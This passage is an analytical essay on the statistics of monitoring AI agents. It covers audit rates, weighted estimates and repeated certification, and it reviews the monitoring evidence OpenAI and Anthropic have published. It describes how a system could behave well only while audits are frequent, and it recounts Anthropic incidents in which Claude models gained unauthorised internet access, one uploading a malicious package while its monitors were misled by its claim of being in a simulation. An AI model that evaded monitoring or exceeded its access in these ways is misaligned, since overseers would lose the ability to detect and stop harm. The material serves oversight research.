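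The minimum audit rate has to apply to each kind of transcript separately. A deployment with an average rate of 2% could have a rate of zero for one language or one type of customer, and reviewers would learn nothing about violations there.

#### Raising quickly, lowering slowly

Auditing too much for a month wastes some of the reviewers' time, but auditing too little can let serious violations through without anyone noticing. The ISO rules reflect this difference by tightening inspection after two rejected lots but reducing it only after at least ten good ones.

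A rule based on all past results reacts too slowly when the detection rate falls. Suppose reviewers recognise 300 of 550 seeded cases, then their detection rate drops to about 30% and they recognise only 17 of the next 55. Pooling all 605 results raises the required audit rate from 29.5% to only about 31%, although a detection rate of 30% requires an audit rate of 46%. If the operator discards the old results after a change alarm, the lower bound on the detection rate, based on the last 55 cases, is 14% and the required audit rate is 97%, which is close to Dodge's return to full inspection. An operator without enough reviewers for that would have to restrict what the system may do until better evidence arrives.

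A sensible policy is to raise the audit rate immediately after an alarm, a confirmed miss or a model update, and to lower it only on scheduled dates and in small steps.

### Keeping estimates valid when the rate changes

Changing the audit rate biases simple averages. Suppose a deployment produces 10,000 transcripts in each of two months. In the first month, 1% contain a violation and reviewers read a random 2%. In the second, 3% contain a violation and the operator has raised the audit rate to 10%. Reviewers find about 2 violations in 200 transcripts and then 30 in 1,000, or 2.7% overall, while the true average is 2%. The estimate is too high because the second month has five times as many reviews as the first.

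Weighting each finding by the inverse of its audit rate corrects this. The 2 violations count as 100 and the 30 count as 300, for a total of 400 in 20,000 transcripts.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* for audits that depend on an AI judge's score. The unweighted average of the audited cases can settle on a wrong value however many audits people carry out. Weighted estimates remain unbiased even if the operator sets each audit probability using earlier results and the current score, provided the probability is never zero and the decision to audit doesn't depend on the verdict. The operator must record each probability when making the decision, since reconstructing it later may be impossible.

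A low minimum audit rate makes guaranteed intervals much wider. The width of Ao and colleagues' intervals for the judge's average error is roughly inversely proportional to the minimum rate, so cutting the minimum from 10% to 1% makes them about ten times as wide, even if the actual audit rate stays the same. These intervals allow for the worst case, and methods that adapt to the observed variance can produce narrower ones.

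Unfinished audits also widen the intervals. In the paper's March 2026 version, Ao and colleagues widen each side of the interval by the number of pending audits divided by the product of the number of evaluated cases and the minimum audit rate. With 50 audits pending among 5,000 cases and a minimum rate of 10%, this adds 10 percentage points to each side. With a minimum rate of 2%, it adds 50 points to each side, which makes the interval useless. An operator who sends reviewers more transcripts than they can finish may therefore learn less.

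### Audits that both catch and measure

Choosing which cases to audit is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts. Playing the best machine so far earns the most now, but trying others may reveal a better one.

Tax authorities face a version of this problem because they want audits both to recover unpaid tax, which favours suspicious returns, and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall, which requires some chance of auditing every return. Henderson and others (2023) proposed selecting returns at random, with higher probabilities for those predicted to yield more. Weighting the results to correct for the unequal probabilities can then still give an unbiased estimate of the total. On data from the US Internal Revenue Service, this approach recovered revenue comparable to that of methods designed only to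 maximise revenue.

In the running example, 5,000 reviews in the high-scoring group would cover 8 misses a month on average. Moving 1,000 of them to the other unflagged transcripts reduces that to 6.4, so the operator gives up 1.6 potential catches a month. The moved reviews will almost never find a violation, but they let the operator notice if violations start to appear in transcripts to which the monitor gives low scores.

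#### Choosing between alternatives

Ao and colleagues apply the same idea to choosing the best of several AI configurations, such as combinations of a model and a prompt. Their procedure, PP-LUCB, scores every case with an AI judge and sends some to people. It combines the AI judge's scores with the human judgments by prediction-powered inference, using inverse-probability weights, and maintains a confidence sequence for each configuration's quality. Each round tests the current leader and the other configuration with the highest upper bound. The procedure stops when the leader's lower bound is above every other configuration's upper bound.

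The March version reports a 90% reduction in audit cost on a customer-support task with three configurations, and the procedure chose the best one in all 40 runs. But the experiment used a preset audit rate of 10%, so the 90% seems to be just the share of cases that people didn't audit. Each run also had at most 200 evaluations, and by the paper's formula, the intervals would still have been wider than the whole scoring scale after that many. Unless the experiment used narrower intervals, the correct choices show that the best configuration was easy to identify, not that the stopping rule had certified it.

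In the November version, four configurations classified 385 customer queries and disagreed on 47. People didn't need to label the other 338, because the correct answers couldn't change the comparison. Labelling only the disagreements cut the total cost by 82% compared with random sampling, and choosing adaptively among them cut the remaining cost by another 9%. In a separate test with four configurations, none of 1,000 PP-LUCB runs gathered enough evidence to stop within 2,000 rounds.

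#### Learning about people who respond

Estimating behaviour is harder when the people under audit know that their behaviour affects future audits. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) considers a planner who repeatedly gives a resource, such as computing time, to whichever person reports the greatest need. The planner can audit the winner afterwards but can't impose fines or take the resource back, so the only punishment is to treat that person less favourably in later rounds.

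If the planner audits winners at a fixed rate, reducing the losses from false reports requires proportionally more audits. Dai and colleagues' adaptive method keeps the total loss below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, while the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 rounds doubles the logarithmic term in the bound on audits, whereas the number of audits at a fixed rate would increase a thousandfold.

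The method has to estimate how often each person would win if everyone were honest, and people can distort this estimate through their early reports. Dai and colleagues therefore let participants flag estimates they believe are biased, and prove that flagging them is in the participants' interest. The result depends on participants valuing future rounds, so it offers little protection against someone who needs to break the rules only once.

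### Repeated certification

An operator may also have to show that each new version of a system is safe enough before lowering its audit rate. Each test can wrongly pass a bad version, so the operator needs a schedule that sets how large a chance of this error to allow in each test. deVadoss compares three schedules in a simulation of 24 certifications in a row. Each audit covers 400 cases, and a version passes if the exact upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. Each version has a 70% chance of having a 2% failure rate, which is acceptable, and a 30% chance of having a failure rate of exactly 5%, in which case it should not pass.

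- Halving gives the first test an error allowance of 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, so that the total stays below 5%.
- A fixed reset gives every test the full 5%.
- Alpha-investing treats the allowance as a budget. Each test that a version fails uses up some of it, and each pass adds to it.

| Schedule | Acceptable versions that pass | Sequences with at least one wrong pass | Wrong passes as a share of all passes (approximate) |
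|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Fixed reset | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

Halving becomes so strict that almost nothing passes after the fifteenth test. Alpha-investing keeps the system in use, but it limits only the share of passes that are wrong. This may be acceptable for minor faults, but not if one wrong pass could cause a disaster.

If an operator knows that there will be 24 tests, giving each an equal share of the 5%, about 0.21%, works better than halving. The chance of any wrong pass is still at most 5%, and 59% of acceptable versions pass. Doubling each audit to 800 cases raises the pass rate for acceptable versions to about 95% while keeping the same 5% limit.

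### A system that waits for fewer audits

All of these rules lower the audit rate after good results, so a system or user that behaves well only while audits are frequent can exploit them. The process that ships 8.2% defective units under Dodge's plan does this. Alpha-investing has the same weakness, because every pass makes later tests easier. Good behaviour at an audit rate of 34% is weak evidence about how such a system will behave at 2%.

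Random selection prevents a violator from choosing transcripts that reviewers won't read. Sealing the list of audits in advance and revealing it afterwards lets outsiders check the selection. Even with both measures, a violator who learns that the overall audit rate has fallen can choose to act while it is low. Keeping the rate secret or varying it at random makes this harder, although it doesn't raise the average chance of getting caught.

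A minimum audit rate limits how much a violator can gain by waiting for audits to become less frequent. If reviewers read each transcript with probability at least f and recognise a violation in a transcript they read with probability r, each violation has at least an f × r chance of discovery, whenever it happens. The table assumes that r is 54.5%, that outcomes are independent and that the violator commits every violation when the audit rate is at its minimum.

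| Minimum audit rate | Average number of violations up to the first catch | Number after which a catch is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,830 | 5,490 |
| 2% | 92 | 274 |
| 10% | 18 | 54 |

Lowering the rate slowly also helps. If Dodge's inspector required 1,000 good units in a row instead of 100, the worst process could ship only 0.9% defective units, because it would have to produce good units for much longer between bad periods.

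These limits are most useful against violations that must be repeated many times to do serious harm. A minimum rate offers little protection against a single irreversible act, and none against a trick that reviewers never recognise. A good audit record therefore does not justify relaxing access restrictions or human approval requirements.

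## What developers' published monitoring figures support

Outsiders checking a developer's monitoring have to rely on what the developer publishes. GovAI knows of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published information about their offline monitoring (reviewing an AI agent's actions after it has taken them). Both companies monitor agents that do internal work, such as coding or helping to train models. They have published several kinds of counts, but few of these bound the detection rate.

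### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitoring model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read all of each agent's inputs, actions and written reasoning. The trade news site IT Brief UK reports the results of the first five months. The table lists OpenAI's four main figures and the rate each one relates to.

| Published figure | Denominator | Reference label | What it bears on |
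|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% monitored | Internal coding traffic | None needed | Coverage |
| No alerts at the highest severity | Tens of millions of trajectories (records of agents' work) | None | Rate of such alerts |
| About 1,000 alerts at moderate severity | The same trajectories | None | False-alarm rate at that level |
| All employee reports also flagged | Employee reports | Employees' judgement | Detection rate for violations that employees notice |

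The unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from bespoke or local setups. Out of 20 million trajectories, that would be about 20,000. This gap hardly matters if violations are equally common in all setups, but they may be more common in unusual ones.

The figure also covers only coding. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports a later outside estimate that 99.2% of traffic from internal Codex agents was eligible for monitoring, compared with 75% to 94% of all agentic traffic from OpenAI's strongest models.

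#### No alerts at the highest severity

OpenAI reserves the highest severity level for rare and serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming. No real conversation triggered it in the five months, so the observed alert rate was exactly zero. A confidence bound is useful only for predicting later months. For 20 million independent trajectories, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one alert in 6.7 million, provided the agents, their work and the monitor stay the same.

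An upper bound on the number of serious violations also depends on d, the probability that the monitor gives such a violation its highest rating. If there are k serious violations and the monitor judges each independently, the chance that none gets the highest rating is (1 − d)ᵏ. The table shows the largest k for which that chance is above 5%.

| Chance that a serious violation triggers the highest alert (d) | Serious violations still possible |
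|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0% | Any number |

These limits are the same for 20 million trajectories as for 90 million. More traffic lowers the bound on the alert rate but provides no information about d, because a monitor that never used its highest rating would also have produced no alerts.

#### About 1,000 moderate alerts

The number of moderate alerts does limit how high the false-alarm rate could be. Even if all 1,000 were false, the rate would be at most 0.005% of trajectories, assuming at least 20 million trajectories, which is a hundredth of the rate in the running example. However, IT Brief UK counts the traffic in trajectories and the alerts in conversations. If conversations averaged ten trajectories each, the limit would be 0.05% of conversations.

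At about seven alerts a day, people can read them all. But a monitor with a low alert rate may also have a poor detection rate, since less sensitive monitors raise fewer alerts.

Many of the moderate alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to produce bad behaviour. These could be the most informative cases in the account, because staff know what they did. But calculating a detection rate requires the number of red-team attempts as well as the number of alerts. For example, 500 red-team alerts would mean a detection rate of 83% if staff made 600 attempts, and 10% if they made 5,000. The severity of the simulated behaviour also matters, because if staff imitated scheming and the monitor rated it only moderate, the absence of alerts at the highest level would be much less reassuring.

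#### Agreement with employee reports

The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This compares two detection channels, and its value depends on how many reports employees made and which violations they notice. The table gives the exact 95% lower bound on the monitor's detection rate for several possible numbers of reports. The last column includes the earlier correction for dependence.

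| Employee reports, all flagged | Bound if employees report a random sample of violations | Bound if they are up to five times as likely to report flagged violations as missed ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 74% | 36% |
| 30 | 90% | 66% |
| 100 | 97% | 87% |

GovAI objects that the agreement is weak evidence if employees catch only obvious cases. This objection is strong for sabotage, because an employee will probably notice an agent that deletes their files but may never notice one that slightly weakens an experiment. In the auditors' study, even people who were looking for sabotage flagged only 55% of the sabotaged assignments. If employees never report subtle sabotage, even 100 reports provide no evidence that the monitor can detect it.

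### Anthropic's tests with synthetic attacks

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. It covers evaluations of offline monitoring, measures that block actions before they happen, and the limitations of both. The offline evaluations use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do.

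In such a test, the count is the number of attacks the monitor flags, and the denominator is the total number of attacks. The reference label is reliable because staff inserted the harmful action themselves. The result therefore gives a valid bound on the monitor's detection rate for attacks of that kind. The bound applies to real violations only if the synthetic attacks are at least as hard to detect. AISI's results showed how much a measured miss rate can depend on the choice of attacks.

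GovAI criticised the omission of the number of attacks that reach human review. Without that number, the published figures barely constrain the pipeline's detection rate. If a monitor flags 45 of 50 synthetic attacks, the published rate is 90%, but the pipeline can detect at most 80% of the attacks if its filters pass 40 of them to reviewers, and at most 10% if they pass only five.

Readers can easily mistake a test of one component for a test of the whole monitoring system. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* about the model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and clarified three days later that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of the system. Such a test can't show that the whole system is strong, but it can show that the system is weak, because a violation that one component misses goes undetected unless another catches it.

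At the time of the Risk Report, offline monitoring didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, says the company has extended it to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. This should increase the number of violations the monitors can detect. But "most" could mean 60% or 99%, and test results from the earlier mix of work may not hold for the broader one.

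Anthropic uses its evidence to support conclusions about harm. Its Risk Report describes catastrophic harm as "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts. If it comes from unknown misalignment that appears everywhere, the report describes it as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Such conclusions depend on the detection rate, but also on how many harmful actions a plan requires and whether detection comes early enough for someone to stop the plan.

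### Anthropic's search for past incidents

Anthropic's searches for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems provide a different kind of evidence because they found four real incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described the first three on July 30.

Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August, when staff gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR came across a set that the first search had missed. The earlier count of three incidents was correct for the 141,000 transcripts searched, but the search should have covered more transcripts.

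The wider search of 481 million transcripts added training environments, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. The search found no incidents of similar or greater severity beyond the four already known.

The first stage escalated 1.9% of transcripts. Because serious incidents were so rare among the known cases, this is also roughly the stage's false-alarm rate, if a false alarm means escalating a transcript without a serious incident. The figure does not measure how many incidents the stage missed in the 472 million transcripts it discarded. Those would include any incident that left no recognisable sign of internet access.

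#### What four out of four supports

The earlier lower bound of 47% on the search's detection rate assumes that the four incidents are a random sample. It also depends on counting incidents rather than runs. One of the incidents consisted of four runs of the same test, so there were seven runs in total. If the search found all seven and they were independent, the bound would be 65%. But the four runs attacked the same target, so they are unlikely to be independent.

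All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a misconfiguration had left internet access open, so they are closely related. If the search was bound to find all of them or none, they count as one trial, and the lower bound is 5%.

The search found no new incidents, which limits how many it could have missed, even though the bound on its detection rate is weak. If the four incidents are a random sample and the search detects each incident independently, its detection rate is at least 40%, with 97.5% confidence. At that rate, the search would have less than a 2.5% chance of missing all of eight further incidents. The 481 million transcripts therefore contain at most seven others, with 95% confidence overall. This calculation fails if other incidents are of a kind that the search can't recognise.

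A random audit could avoid that assumption, but it would require an impossible amount of reading. To certify that the search found at least half of all such incidents, reviewers would have to rule out five or more misses, which means they would have to read about 213 million of the discarded transcripts and find no incidents. Seeding the transcripts with artificial incidents would take far less work. If staff seeded 14 and the search found all of them, Anthropic could claim a detection rate of at least 80% for incidents of that kind. The claim would be broader if the seeded incidents varied in how the models reached the internet and what they did there.

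#### Would the monitors have caught the incidents?

Anthropic also tested several monitors on the incidents. The classifiers that accompany Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents in the July report. A second set of classifiers, which blocks dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code, would have blocked two of the three. The exact 95% intervals for the two detection rates are 29% to 100% and 9% to 99%, so these results can't show which set has the higher rate.

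New offline monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring. This miss is the most useful result because its cause could affect many other cases, although a single miss barely narrows the estimate of the detection rate. A second monitor that reads the same reasoning may make the same mistake, in which case multiplying the two miss rates would greatly understate the chance that both fail.

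Anthropic reports that its new live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviours. If staff adjusted the monitors after studying the incidents, those incidents can't provide an unbiased test, just as a threshold chosen on test data has to be tested on fresh cases. Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents could provide fresh cases, though the company is cautious about how far results from simulations apply to the real world.

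### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can examine evidence that the public doesn't see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim is correct, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training.

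Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about monitoring. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic and a 1% chance of being capable of it. If the pipeline detects nothing, the risk is one in 1,000. If it detects 80% of attempts in time, the risk is one in 5,000. A reviewer could call both risks low. But if the chance that the model is capable rises to 50%, the risks become one in 20 and one in 100, and the conclusion depends much more on the detection rate. Developers will have to replace arguments from limited capabilities as models improve, and they will need the evidence about detection by then.

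Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. As with a monitor, the weight of a reassuring result depends on how often the process would detect a problem. If the process would conclude "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, that conclusion multiplies the odds of low risk by only about 1.6.

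METR based its review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes the review as relatively lightweight. It checked Anthropic's reasoning and evidence but did not independently test the monitors. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the publication process. However, if developers used such rights to block unfavourable reviews, readers of the published ones would overestimate how often reviewers agree with developers.

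### What GovAI asks companies to report

GovAI makes five recommendations to companies that monitor internal agents:

1. Report the share of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
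5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks that might occur.

Multiplying the first three shares gives a point estimate of the pipeline's detection rate, but calculating a confidence bound requires the underlying counts. Suppose a company reports that 80% of synthetic attacks reached reviewers, who escalated 75% of those. The estimate is 60% before allowing for coverage. If there were 50 attacks, reviewers escalated 30 and the exact 95% lower bound is 47%, but if there were only five, they escalated three and the bound is 19%.

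If the company monitors only 75% of its traffic and violations are equally common in the rest, the bound falls from 47% to 36%. The separate figures by deployment type that GovAI requests would show where coverage is incomplete.

Reports of detection times should also include the attacks that nobody detected. OpenAI said higher-severity cases go to human review within 30 minutes, but this figure covers only the cases its monitor caught. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 synthetic attacks, a median detection time based on those 30 ignores the 20 they missed. Reporting the share of all 50 detected within an hour, a day and a week is more informative. An operator can then compare these shares with how quickly an agent could do damage.

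The recommendations concern detection. To judge whether the pipeline is workable, a reader also needs to know how many harmless transcripts it sends to reviewers. If that number is not reported, a company could raise its reported detection rate just by lowering the monitor's threshold.

### Why developers withhold detail

Developers have reasons to keep some of this evidence private. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Anthropic let an internal review team and METR read the removed text and asked both whether the removals were appropriate.

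Competition can justify much larger redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, rather than monitoring. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers could at least tell which conclusions they had to take on trust.

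In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. She adds that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. An auditor can check whether a monitor caught 45 of 50 specified cases much more easily than whether monitoring is "robust".

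A monitor's prompt, its threshold and the exact text of a successful attack could help someone evade it, so secrecy about them is easier to justify than secrecy about test results. Publishing that the monitor caught 45 of 50 attacks would reveal almost nothing about how to evade it. Detailed coverage figures are a harder case because they could show people or models which activity goes unmonitored. A developer could give those figures to an outside evaluator and publish the lowest coverage of any deployment type without naming the type. Total traffic may be commercially sensitive, but the bound on a seeded test doesn't depend on it.

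### The counts needed for a detection bound

To calculate a bound on a pipeline's detection rate and judge whether it applies to the deployment, a reader needs:

- **Coverage:** the share of transcripts monitored in each type of deployment, and the period.
- **Seeded cases:** how many there were of each kind, how many separate scenarios they came from, and how staff chose them.
- **Losses at each stage:** how many of those same cases the monitor flagged, how many reached a reviewer and how many the reviewer recognised, with the time each took.
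- **Reviewer workload:** how many harmless transcripts reached reviewers, and how many they wrongly reported.
- **Checks outside the monitor:** how many unflagged transcripts people read, how they selected them and what they found, along with the number of violations discovered by other means and how many of those the monitor had flagged.
- **Versions and repeated tests:** which model, monitor and threshold the figures describe, and how many times the developer ran the test or changed the system before reporting a result.
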